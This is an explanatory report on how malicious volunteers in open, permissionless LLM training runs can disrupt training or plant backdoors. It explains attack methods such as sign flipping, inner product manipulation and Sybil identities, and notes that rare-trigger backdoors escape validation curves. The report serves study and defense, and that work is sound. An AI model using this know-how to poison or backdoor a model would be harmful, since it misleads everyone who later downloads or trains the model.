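# Malicious Volunteers in Open AI Training: Disrupting the Run or Planting a Backdoor

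## How an open volunteer training run works

In an open training run, contributors join over the internet, with little or no vetting, to train one shared machine-learning model, usually a large language model. Each contributor is a person or machine that computes part of the training, either for nothing or for a reward. Strangers supply many or all of the processors, whereas companies ordinarily train such models in a datacenter, on thousands of processors under one owner's control. The organizers of an open run usually release the finished model for anyone to download.

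Every contributor helps set the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. A malicious contributor, one who deliberately departs from the agreed procedure, can keep the model from learning or add a hidden behavior while letting it learn well. The technical literature calls such contributors "Byzantine", a term that also covers faulty machines.

### One round

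Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of a round the contributors hold identical copies of the model. Each takes a batch of text and runs the model on it. At every position the model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a single number, the loss, measures how badly those probabilities fit the actual text. From the loss the contributor computes a gradient: the direction and size of the change to the parameters that this batch calls for. The contributors share their gradients, an aggregation rule combines them into one change, and everyone applies it. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, write the step as

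θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α Σ wₖΔₖ

Here θ is the full list of parameters, Δₖ is what contributor k submitted, wₖ is the weight that submission receives, and α, the learning rate, sets the size of each update. The minus sign is there because a gradient points toward higher loss. Plain averaging among K contributors sets every wₖ to 1/K.

Suppose a parameter has a value of 0.50 and three contributors report gradients of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 for it. The mean gradient is 0.4, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the parameter becomes 0.46. Each contributor affects the new value, but none sets it alone. The same calculation updates every other parameter, and the next round starts from the new values.

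### Pseudo-gradients

Machines in a datacenter exchange gradients at every training step, but home connections are too slow for that. A gradient contains one number for each parameter, so a model with several billion parameters produces gradients of tens of gigabytes. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one exchange over a residential uplink of a few hundred megabits per second would take tens of minutes, while a datacenter finishes a whole training step in under a second.

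The usual remedy is to talk less often. Each contributor trains alone for some number of steps, H, and then submits only the total change. This total is a pseudo-gradient: the shared parameters at the start of the round minus the contributor's own parameters at the end. The other contributors treat it as they would a gradient. ("Update" is the general word for whatever a contributor submits to change the model, whichever of the two it is.)

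Contributors can also shrink what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which H was 30 and each contributor split its pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 values and sent only 64 from each block. Each value sent took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed at ordinary 32-bit precision, a 146-fold reduction. Contributors stored the remainder locally and added it, slightly reduced, to the next round's pseudo-gradient, so that small but persistent changes eventually got through. Each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication.

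This saving makes the work harder to check. A pseudo-gradient is the net result of thirty training steps that nobody else observed, and compression and leftovers carried over from earlier rounds alter it further before it arrives.

### Who does the averaging

In the simplest design, a coordinating server collects all the updates, averages them and sends back the new model. Everyone has to trust the server, and its connection has to carry everyone's traffic.

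In peer-to-peer averaging, the participants divide the parameter list into slices. Each participant receives one slice from all the others, averages it and returns the result. This divides traffic evenly, but whoever averages a slice decides what everybody else gets for that part of the model. Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora, has contributors send their slices to machines it operates, and only those machines do the averaging. Avraham and colleagues give reliability as the reason, since an averager that drops out mid-round leaves its slice unfinished for everyone. The restriction also excludes dishonest averagers.

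Covenant-72B used a third arrangement. Each contributor uploaded its compressed pseudo-gradient to cloud storage that the others could read, then downloaded the selected updates and averaged them itself. If all contributors use the same list of updates and the same averaging rule, they arrive at the same model without relying on anyone else to compute the average.

### Checkpoints, validators and hashes

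People join and leave throughout such a run, so organizers save checkpoints, which are complete copies of the training state. A newcomer downloads the latest one and catches up. In Agora, the checkpoint is usually out of date by the time the download ends, so the newcomer spends 400 steps only taking in the others' averages. For the next 100 steps, it processes real batches without yet affecting the average. The newcomer builds on whatever the checkpoint contains, so whoever supplies it has to be trustworthy.

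A validator is a participant that checks or scores other participants' updates. In Templar-1B, the run in the 2025 paper, and again in Covenant-72B, validators used a scoring system called Gauntlet, which mainly tests whether an update lowers the loss on sample text. The scores determined which updates were included in the average.

Checks of this kind often rely on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, changing one bit gives a different string, and finding another file with the same string is infeasible. For example, the community training project described in CrowdGPT's model card *Crowd-v1* publishes a hash of its starting weights, made with the standard function SHA-256, so that anyone can confirm that a downloaded copy is intact.

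A commitment is another use of the same property. A contributor publishes the hash of a value first and reveals the value later, and anyone can then verify that the two match. This could prevent copying, a problem Lidin and colleagues met in Templar-1B. Updates sat in storage that every participant could read, so a lazy contributor could post someone else's update as its own before the round closed. If all contributors had to commit before any of them revealed, nobody would see another's update in time to copy it. Templar-1B instead gave each contributor its own data to train on. A commitment shows only that the value has not changed since the contributor committed to it, not that the update is good.

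Hashes also don't show how many people are taking part. In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many contributors. Safeguards that assume dishonest contributors are a minority, including aggregation rules built to limit the influence of bad updates, can fail if one attacker controls enough identities. Templar-1B had no control over who registered, and its designers tried to make splitting into several identities unprofitable by having rewards grow with the square of a contributor's score. In a simplified case, ten weak identities each score a tenth of what one strong identity would. Each then earns a hundredth of the reward, and together they earn a tenth. This deters people who take part for the money, but an attacker who wants to damage or alter the model may accept the loss.

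### The difference from federated learning

Much of the research on malicious contributors comes from federated learning, in which phones, hospitals or other holders of private data train a shared model without handing the data over. The server receives only updates. Without the data, it cannot repeat the calculation behind an update, so it can only check whether the update looks unusual. Honest updates may also look unusual, because people's data differ.

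Open training runs of language models usually train on public text. Templar-1B and the Agora run both used FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web pages, and the organizers of Covenant-72B prepared the text in advance and hosted it for contributors to download. Honest contributors work on random portions of the same corpus, so their updates should resemble one another. Because the corpus is public, anyone who knows the starting model, the exact data and the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a calculation) can in principle redo a contributor's work and compare the results.

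Checking a contributor's work by repeating it is difficult in practice. To repeat one contributor's round in Covenant-72B, a checker would need a comparable machine for the same 20 minutes. Templar-1B didn't prescribe a calculation to repeat. Its organizers gave contributors a baseline script and invited them to improve it, so Lidin and colleagues can only estimate that the model was trained on between 100 and 200 billion tokens. A validator who reran the baseline script would have gotten results that didn't match those of the most diligent contributors, because they had improved the script.

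### The runs so far

| Run | Parameters | Training text | Who could join | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Approved contributors | Lidin and colleagues, 2026 |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | Approved contributors | Lidin and colleagues, 2026 |
| Templar-1B | 1.2 billion | 100–200 billion tokens (estimate) | Anyone | Lidin and colleagues, 2025 |
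| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | About 1.1 trillion tokens | Anyone with at least eight B200 GPUs | Lidin and colleagues, 2026 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | Anyone whose software and connection passed a check | Avraham and colleagues |
| Crowd-v1 | About 657 million | None at release | No rule on the model card | CrowdGPT |

The first two runs were open mainly in that their machines were far apart. INTELLECT-1, organized by the company Prime Intellect, used at most 14 nodes with a total of 112 H100 processors. According to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*, members of the public could contribute only by renting processors that the company had selected, at around $20 an hour, so they were contributing money more than hardware. Psyche is a network from the AI developer Nous Research. *Democratizing AI*, by Nous engineers, describes peer-to-peer software that can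 reduce each transmitted value to its sign, plus or minus.

Templar-1B dropped the approved list and let anyone register. Each round averaged the updates from the 15 contributors with the highest scores. Covenant-72B also let anyone register, but it expected every contributor to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 datacenter GPUs, which rules out nearly all hobbyists. Each round used updates from at most 20 contributors. On average, 24.4 contributors submitted updates and 16.9 had theirs used. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 distinct identifiers over the whole run and call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because identifiers can change hands. But the true number could be lower if some participants held several identifiers at once.

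Pluralis-8B, the run on which Pluralis tested Agora, came closer to the volunteer ideal. Over 40 days it used 330 contributor nodes, most of them consumer graphics cards. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. A gatekeeper program verified each newcomer's software package, and the organizers set a minimum connection speed. Pluralis divided the model into seven consecutive stages, gave each contributor a copy of only one, and kept the first and last stages on its own machines.

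CrowdGPT published Crowd-v1 before training the model. The weights on the page are random, generated from a fixed seed so that anyone can reproduce them. (The page also gives a second size of 502 million parameters, but the listed dimensions give 657 million.) The model card describes no vetting of contributors or checks on their updates, and its published hashes cover only the initial weights.

### Where a contributor can interfere

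A contributor can first interfere with the run through its training data. It may train on text other than what it received, or on an altered version of that text. If it carries out every later step correctly, the resulting gradient is a correct calculation from the wrong data.

A contributor can also tamper with the computation by skipping steps, using a stale copy of the model, or optimizing for its own purpose. Agora's software includes rules that shut a machine down when it produces invalid values or keeps missing the averaging. These rules work well against accidents, but they run on the contributor's own computer, so stopping a hostile owner depends on the gatekeeper's check of the software.

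A contributor can also send something other than what it computed, since the others see only what it sends. Lidin and colleagues point out that a single enormous update could wreck an average before any score had time to fall, so Templar-1B rescaled all updates to equal size. Where contributors hold only one stage of the model, as in Pluralis-8B, they send intermediate results as well as updates. Honest contributors at the other stages use those results in their own calculations, so a false result makes their gradients wrong.

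In peer-to-peer designs where contributors average one another's updates, a malicious contributor can receive honest updates and return a false mean. It doesn't need to outweigh the honest majority, because it computes that part of the result itself.

The checking step gives attackers their last opening, and perhaps their most powerful one. A dishonest validator can pass an accomplice's updates and reject honest ones. Templar-1B required its validators to deposit a stake of cryptocurrency tokens, which they could lose for misconduct. But for simplicity, the validator with the largest stake also chose which updates entered the average and told newcomers where to find the checkpoint.

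## Disruption and backdoors defined and told apart

A malicious contributor can use any of these openings to disrupt training or to plant a backdoor. Disruption makes the model learn less, or learn more slowly. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a particular word, pattern or situation. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives two examples of backdoors: an image classifier that labels some green cars as birds but recognizes other cars, and a text model that suggests one particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is."

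Researchers use several names for this division. Disruption also goes by "untargeted," "availability" or "convergence" attack, while backdoors come under "targeted" or "integrity" attacks.

### The definitions

Both definitions compare the attacked model with the model the same run would have produced if every contributor had been honest. The comparison uses each model's average loss on ordinary text that it did not train on.

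An attack is disruption if it raises this loss by more than some small margin after a given number of steps, or if it increases the number of steps needed to reach a target loss. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (2022) describes the same two outcomes for distorted gradients, low test accuracy or slow convergence. They need not occur together, since a slowed run that gets enough extra computing may still produce as good a model as an honest run.

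An attack is a backdoor if the ordinary loss stays within the margin while the attack success rate on triggered inputs exceeds a threshold. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, define the rate as

attack success rate = (triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output) ÷ (all triggered inputs tested)

They pair it with the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. In most of the attacks they survey, the attacker succeeds only if both are high.

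The threshold for counting a backdoor as working depends on the behavior it triggers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger, and counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised the perplexity of the generated text by more than 50. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 50 means the text is as hard to predict as a random choice among 50 equally likely tokens. For a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, they measured the attack success rate. They also checked the backdoor's precision by measuring how often the model stayed in English without the trigger, and how often it did so after a string that merely resembled the trigger.

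A backdoor that works only occasionally can be enough for some attackers. If the hidden behavior appears on 10% of triggered requests, someone who can repeat the request 20 times has an 88% chance of seeing it at least once. An attacker who can try only once needs a much higher rate.

### What a validation curve shows

Organizers usually follow a run by its validation curve, which plots the average loss on held-out text against the number of training steps. Suppose that a fraction e of the held-out documents contain the trigger, that the loss on those rises by D, and that the loss L on the others doesn't change. The new average is

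(1 − e)L + e(L + D) = L + eD

Covenant-72B has a vocabulary of 262,208 tokens. A model that guessed uniformly among them would have a loss of ln 262,208, or about 12.5, while a well-trained language model typically has a loss of around 2 or 3. A D of 10 therefore means that the model has lost nearly everything it learned in training. If the validation set has 10,000 documents whose losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the average loss is 0.5/√10,000, or 0.005.

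| Attack | e | D | Rise in average loss | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption, moderate | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Disruption, very slight | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1 |
| Backdoor, trigger in one document per thousand | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Backdoor, trigger in one document per million | 0.000001 | 10 | 0.00001 | 0.002 |
| Backdoor, secret string absent from ordinary text | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

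Moderate disruption is obvious in the validation average, although it does far less damage to any single document than the backdoors do to a triggered one. If a trigger occurs in one document per million, the validation set would need ten billion documents for the backdoor to raise the average by two standard errors. Testing the same 10,000 documents at every checkpoint cancels much of the sampling noise, but it doesn't help detect the backdoor, because 99% of such sets contain no triggered document.

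The calculation assumes that a backdoor does not change the loss on other text, and the evidence for this is good, at least for simple backdoors. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that models with a gibberish backdoor behaved indistinguishably from unpoisoned ones when the trigger was absent. Held-out text from a poisoned corpus could even make a backdoored model look better than an honest one. The backdoored model should have a lower loss on held-out poisoned documents, since it has learned to expect gibberish after the trigger. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

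### What each attacker needs

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) warns that one machine can be enough to disrupt a training run that has no checks. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues simulated federated learning with plain averaging and found that falsified updates from 0.01% of the clients cut accuracy on one dataset from 83.4% to 73.4%. Simple limits on updates make disruption considerably harder. With existing robust aggregation rules, even 1% of clients usually reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likewise concludes that attacks on a federated model's overall accuracy usually require control of a large percentage of the clients.

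A backdoor needs to prevail only on the triggered inputs, so the influence an attacker needs depends on how often honest contributors train on similar inputs. Sun and colleagues tried to make a model read certain people's handwritten 7s as 1s, while honest users held correctly labeled examples of those same 7s. The attack weakened once the attackers made up less than 1% of users. If the trigger were a secret string, honest training would not correct the backdoor in this way, because no honest contributor has text that contains the string. Still, backdoors don't always need fewer attackers than disruption does. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) achieved both on an image classifier with 20% of the workers.

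Timing matters to both attackers. A disruptor can waste computation at any point in the run, but must usually continue until near the end to make the finished model worse, because honest training repairs much of the damage. In tests with 1-billion-parameter models, Avraham and colleagues found that quality fell only when fewer than about 85% of participants completed the averaging, and that it recovered fully once the failing nodes were gone.

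Honest training also wears away backdoors. Nguyen and colleagues compared 16 attack strategies, and 12 required the malicious clients to keep contributing over many rounds. The other four could work in a single round, but three of them were effective only when the model was close to its final state. An attacker with one chance therefore wants to know when the run will end, which can change during training. In Covenant-72B, participation was lower than planned, so the organizers held the learning rate flat for 13,500 steps before lowering it again. Each round had 30 steps and took about 21 minutes, so this delayed the end by six to seven days.

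Persistence matters mostly for backdoors. After the last round, the organizers may train the model further without the volunteers, as Lidin and colleagues did with 14.8 billion tokens of fine-tuning, and the attacker can no longer reinforce the backdoor. How well backdoors survive this is uncertain. Souly and colleagues saw the success rate of their language-switching backdoor decline slowly over at least 1,700 steps of clean training, and the speed of the decline depended on how they had planted it. They call earlier findings on survival through safety training inconclusive. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* reports models that still produced gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts after alignment training, which teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. A different backdoor, which Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) planted in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised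 Post-Training*, worked in 60% of cases after safety training.

The attackers also need different kinds of secrecy. A disruptor who only wants to waste time has to hide which contributor is responsible, so that the organizers can't exclude that contributor. An attacker who plants a backdoor has to hide the attack itself until someone uses the trigger, which may be long after the model is released.

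### The argument that disruption is the lesser threat

Many researchers focus on backdoors because they consider disruption less serious. Baruch and colleagues call disruption "not very interesting" because the attacker gains no future benefit, and the server notices the attack and can respond, for example by blocking groups of workers and watching what happens to training. Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *CARVY-FL* that attacks on overall performance visibly reduce accuracy on clean data, which makes it possible to respond with defenses or retraining.

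The argument, applied to an open training run, is that the organizers can see disruption in the validation curve and return to a checkpoint from before the attack, so they lose only time. A backdoor that nobody notices reaches everyone who downloads the model.

Experience in datacenters suggests that checkpoints help a training run recover from interruptions. According to Avraham and colleagues, the training of Meta's Llama 3 405B was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Frequent checkpoints, spare machines and automatic restarts allowed it to continue.

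But disruption can go unnoticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a federated model that reaches 85% accuracy without an attack and between 78% and 82% with one. Its provider never sees the 85%, so it assumes the lower figure is the best achievable. They also suggest that a company can profit from making a competitor's service slightly worse, a motive that Baruch and colleagues overlook.

This is a particular problem for an unprecedented run, because nobody knows what its loss should be. Late in the training of Covenant-72B, the loss and several other measures began to level off. The organizers reduced the outer learning rate, the α in the update formula, from 1 to 0.65, which helped. Nothing suggests sabotage, but a patient attacker might have produced a similar plateau. The finished model scored 80.6% on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, against 82.9% and 84.3% for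 two models of similar size trained in datacenters. Lidin and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to differences in data and training methods. They may well be right, but the gap is about as large as the damage that Shejwalkar and colleagues say a provider would not notice.

Pluralis had a better baseline for its 8.6-billion-parameter model, a centralized reference run whose loss the volunteer run followed closely. However, a project that can afford a full-size reference run has little need for volunteers. Smaller reference runs cost less, but the organizers must extrapolate from them, and a slight attack can go unnoticed if its effect is smaller than the forecast's error.

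Returning to a checkpoint also works less well than assumed in the argument. The organizers have to know when the attack began, and if it was gradual, the recent checkpoints already contain some of the damage. Going back also doesn't remove the attacker, who may rejoin under another name. Suppose checkpoints are two hours apart and the organizers need six hours to notice an attack. Each attack then loses the run seven hours on average, made up of the six hours before anyone notices and one hour of good work since the last clean checkpoint. An attacker who strikes once a day destroys 29% of the run's progress, and one who strikes every seven hours stops it almost entirely.

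In a datacenter, the owner replaces a faulty processor and the rest stay in place, but volunteers may leave. Avraham and colleagues point out that if every departure forced a restart and nodes left every few minutes, a run would make little net progress. They designed Agora to continue without restarting when a node disappears, but this doesn't help if the shared model has been corrupted.

"Only time" also understates the loss, because time is what the volunteers are giving. Someone who has paid for a week of electricity and then sees the week's work discarded has a good reason to quit, and each departure slows the run for those who remain. How many would leave is a guess. Defending against attacks also takes resources, and *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* notes that in many practical settings the extra computation and communication of attack-tolerant training outweigh the benefits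 of collaborating.

Disruption is probably a lesser threat than a backdoor to people who use the finished model, but it may be worse for the people training the model because it can stop them from finishing it.

### Borderline cases

**A trigger that produces gibberish.** This is a backdoor by the definitions above, because the model works normally until the trigger appears. Researchers often call it a "denial-of-service" attack, which makes it sound like disruption. The classification depends on the trigger being rare. If the model broke down after every comma, e would be close to 1 and the attack would be disruption.

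*Hail to the Thief* (2025) uses the same label for a different attack, on decentralized reinforcement learning in which participants train on answers that others generated. When a quarter of the participants were malicious, the honest models began to write longer answers. The experimenters measured this attack by answer length and the other attacks by attack success rate. Longer answers can increase the computation per step without raising the loss or the number of steps, so the definition of disruption should count that increase too.

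**A model made worse at one subject.** If 1% of the validation text is about chemistry and the loss on it rises by 0.5, the average rises by only 0.005, or one standard error in the example above. Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning*, show how much an average can conceal, even without an attacker. When they made the contributors' data more uneven, overall accuracy on pictures of clothing fell from 90.1% to 88.0%, while the gap between the best and worst categories grew from 24 to 46 points. (The larger gap varied greatly between repetitions.)

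NIST calls a deliberate attack of this kind subpopulation poisoning. It is best understood as disruption confined to one subject. A separate validation curve for chemistry would reveal it, and the organizers could plot one without knowing any secret. If the attacker instead wanted the model to give a specific false answer to certain chemistry questions, without affecting its performance on the rest of the subject, the attack would be a backdoor and those questions would be the trigger.

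**A political slant with no trigger** fits neither definition. It may hardly change the loss on ordinary text, since slanted sentences can be as fluent and predictable as others, and anyone who asks about the topic sees the slant. It may also be impossible to prove that there was an attack. *Vision Paper* (2026), on distributed training of language models from people's preferences, compares a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions with an attacker who injects medical misinformation. Their gradients can be indistinguishable. The paper proposes comparing updates with those of a few trusted participants, but acknowledges that this would not establish which kind of contributor sent them. It would also give the trusted participants the power to decide which opinions are normal.

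**A free rider who sends copied work** disrupts the run mildly, but wants the reward and would rather the run succeeded. Suppose a round averages 20 updates and one is a copy of another. If the updates are otherwise independent and equally noisy, the average is about as noisy as one from 18 contributors, so training slows slightly. Covenant-72B's validators looked for copying by comparing how much an update reduced the loss on the contributor's assigned data and on other data. They gave the contributor a negative score if the loss fell more on the other data.

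A machine with overheating memory or a bad connection can produce the same wrong numbers as an attacker. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a detector cannot tell such a fault from deliberate corruption, and a filter doesn't need to, since it should discard the update either way. Intent matters when the organizers decide whether to ban a contributor or take its deposit. In this report, "disruption" means a deliberate attack, and an accidental failure is called a "fault" even when it does the same damage.

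Faults are much less likely to explain a backdoor, because random errors don't train a model to give one chosen answer to one chosen phrase. But training data that nobody tampered with might. NIST cites a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data without assumptions about the attack. A model that reacts oddly to a rare string may have learned to do so from ordinary web text.

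## Making training diverge or slow down

Plain averaging has no defense against even one disruptor. Each update enters the sum with a fixed weight, so a contributor who knows what the others are sending can choose an update that makes the result any value it likes. In the earlier example, three contributors report gradients of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 for one parameter, giving a mean of 0.4. The third can change the mean to −0.4 by sending −1.7 instead. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that the same holds for every rule that adds up the updates with fixed nonzero weights. Giving the attacker a weight of zero would solve the problem, but that requires identifying the attacker first.

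An attacker who can't see the other updates can't steer the mean so exactly, but a large enough update will still dominate it. Templar-1B prevents this by making all updates the same size, and Covenant-72B did something similar by scaling each update relative to the median size.

### Seven attackers among sixteen

Once size is under control, attackers need numbers. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* tests its defenses on 16 contributors of whom 7 are malicious, and the same numbers show what a large minority does to a plain average. Let g be the gradient on which the honest contributors agree, apart from noise. Nine contributors send g and seven send −g:

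(9g − 7g) / 16 = g/8

The average still points in the right direction, but it is only one eighth of its proper size, so training is much slower. If the attackers also multiply their updates by λ, the average becomes (9 − 7λ)g/16. This reaches zero at λ = 9/7, or about 1.29, and above that every round pushes the model toward higher loss. A single attacker among the 20 contributors of a full Covenant-72B round would have to multiply its update by more than 19 to reverse the average. Without that scaling, it would shrink the average by only a tenth.

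Raising the learning rate eightfold doesn't repair the damage. Honest gradients are noisy because each comes from a different batch, and reversing a gradient doesn't change the size of its noise. The average under attack therefore has the usual noise but an eighth of the signal. Restoring the original signal-to-noise ratio would take 64 times as much data per update.

Templar-1B ended each aggregation by keeping only the sign of every entry in the average. The reduced size of the average therefore doesn't matter, but the signs become unreliable. Suppose a parameter's gradient is half as large as the typical error in one contributor's estimate of it, and the errors follow a normal distribution. The average from sixteen honest contributors then has the right sign in 98% of rounds, but this falls to 60% if seven of them reverse their gradients.

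### What the standard attacks exploit

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* uses six attacks that recur throughout this literature.

| Attack | What the attackers send | What it exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Sign flipping | Their own gradients, reversed | Opposite updates cancel in an average |
| Random direction | Large vectors in one shared random direction | Errors in a common direction add up |
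| Label flipping | Correct calculations on wrongly labeled data | The result is a real gradient of ordinary size |
| Delayed gradients | Real gradients from many steps ago | A gradient fits only the model it came from |
| Inner product manipulation | The honest average, reversed and rescaled | Many rules limit the size of an error but not its direction |
| "A Little Is Enough" | Values shifted slightly within the honest spread | Honest updates disagree, which hides a small error |

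The shared direction matters in the second attack because seven identical vectors add up to seven times the length of one, while seven independent random vectors of equal length add up to only about √7, or 2.6, times that length. In a model with billions of parameters, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, so the attack moves the parameters to where the loss is higher rather than directly undoing learning. Independent noise can also do harm, and *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) notes that it does so particularly in later rounds, when honest updates lie closer together.

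Researchers devised label flipping for classifiers. A language model's only label is the next token, so the equivalent attack is to train on text with wrong continuations. An attacker can also send delayed gradients, which take no special preparation and which an honest machine also sends when it falls behind.

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) introduced the inner product manipulation attack. The inner product of two vectors is positive if they point in broadly the same direction and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. For training to make progress, the combined update must have a positive inner product with the true gradient. The aggregation rules attacked in the paper guaranteed only that the combined update would stay within a certain distance of the honest average. Suppose that distance is 0.3 for some parameter. When the true gradient is 2, the result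 lies between 1.7 and 2.3 and does no harm. Late in training, the gradient may be 0.1, and a result of −0.2 is still within that distance but moves the parameter the wrong way. The attack therefore gets easier as the model nears convergence.

The attack in *A Little Is Enough* keeps malicious updates within the normal variation among honest contributors' updates. The attackers estimate the mean and standard deviation of each parameter's updates, then all report the same value, slightly to one side of the mean. If 24 of 50 contributors do this, only two honest contributors need to report values further out on that side for the attackers' value to become the median. Baruch and colleagues point out that the attackers don't need to see anyone else's data. When all contributors draw their data from the same source, as in most open runs, the attackers can estimate the mean and standard deviation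 well enough from updates computed on their own machines.

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) attributes the attack's success to the difficulty of telling random noise from hostile drift. The two look alike in a single round, but over many rounds the noise partly cancels while the drift adds up. If a fifth of 51 contributors shift their values by one standard deviation, the plain average moves by 0.2 standard deviations, compared with ordinary noise of about 0.14. After 100 rounds, the drift has grown to 20 standard deviations and the noise to only 1.4.

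The same name can refer to different attacks in different papers, so results reported under one name may not be comparable. In *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026), a "mimic" attacker behaves honestly for a while and then sends the honest contributors' average, reversed and enlarged. In *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025), a mimic attacker repeatedly copies one unusual honest contributor, which gives that contributor's data too much weight.

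### The original experiments

Baruch et al. and Xie et al. both demonstrated their attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color pictures in ten classes. Baruch et al.'s network reached 59.6% accuracy without attackers. When 20% of the workers were malicious, accuracy dropped by 28% under plain averaging and by 45%, 52% and 66% under three robust rules. These drops must be relative, because accuracy can't fall 66 points from 59.6%, so the remaining accuracies were about 43%, 33%, 29% and 20%.

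The undefended average did best because it diluted the attackers' values with everyone else's. Krum, which adopts the single update closest to its neighbors, did worst because it could adopt the attackers' update whole. Averaging still isn't safe, since a cruder attack would have ruined it. The network was also weak, whereas *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* starts from 93.5% accuracy on the same images.

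Xie and colleagues used 25 workers and let training make some progress before the attack began. Twelve malicious workers (48%) made training fail under the median by sending large reversed vectors, and eleven (44%) made it fail under Krum by sending small ones. Even sending zeros was enough to stall training under the median. Earlier tests of Krum had been reassuring partly because the simulated attackers sent huge reversed vectors, which Krum easily discards. In both of the failures Xie and colleagues found, however, the attackers were close to a majority.

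### Tests on language models

Recent work has moved toward language models, but the models are often small or the tasks narrow. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* includes a model that predicts text one character at a time. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) attacks the fine-tuning of models with 0.5 and 1.2 billion parameters. Its task is to sort texts into four or ten topics, which is much closer to labeling pictures than to pre-training.

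The most informative tests of pre-training concern runs like Pluralis-8B, in which each contributor holds one stage of the model. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found that reversed signs or added noise from a malicious stage could keep a language model from converging even after many steps. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 5,000 steps on 128 workers, which formed eight copies of a sixteen-stage pipeline. A quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious, and a quarter of those attacked at any one time. They corrupted either the intermediate results passed forward through the model or the gradients passed back. Without any defense, the final validation losses included these:

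| What the attackers sent | Loss, intermediate results corrupted | Loss, gradients corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct values (no attack) | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Reversed values | 4.11 | 3.89 |
| Zeros | 11.76 | 3.94 |
| Values 100 steps old | 7.68 | 10.16 |
| Correct values plus random noise | 3.89 | 10.81 |
| Small shifts in the manner of "A Little Is Enough" | 7.68 | 4.18 |

A model guessing uniformly among the roughly 128,000 tokens of Llama 3's vocabulary would have a loss of 11.76, so this model had learned nothing usable. Sending old values was among the most destructive attacks here, whereas *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* left delayed gradients out of its language-model test because they did so little. This is probably because an old gradient is averaged with many others, while the next stage of a pipeline has nothing else to work from. The losses in the table are therefore a poor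 guide to how much damage the same attacks would do to averaged updates.

There is less evidence about training in which participants communicate rarely. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* tested a method with several local steps between exchanges against sign flipping, label flipping and inner product manipulation. In recognizing handwritten digits, the method reached the same target accuracy as one that communicated at every step, using about a fifth of the traffic but taking about 50% longer. The closest evidence for language models comes from Templar-1B, where Lidin and colleagues observed that scaling contributions to equal size greatly reduced the effect of bad contributors.

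Infrequent communication gives attackers more time to coordinate. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* left "A Little Is Enough" and inner product manipulation out of its language-model test because the attackers would have had to exchange gradients among themselves at every step, which is hard to do quickly over a real network. In a run that communicates every 20 minutes, they would have plenty of time. Each bad round also matters more, because it replaces many steps of training. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) models runs that use only some contributors in each round, so the attackers' share varies. If 30% of a large pool is malicious and each round draws ten contributors at random, attackers hold a majority in about one round in 21.

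### Sudden divergence and slow degradation

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested 24 attacks on this model without a defense in place. Thirteen raised the loss by less than 0.9, and the model kept learning, but less well. The other eleven raised it by more than 3.8. In those runs training diverged, meaning that the parameters moved so far that the model lost most of what it had learned or never learned much.

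Organizers will almost certainly notice divergence, but slow degradation looks like many other training problems. Covenant-72B, for example, hit a late plateau at about 110,000 local steps (roughly round 3,700), which Lidin and colleagues eased by lowering the outer learning rate.

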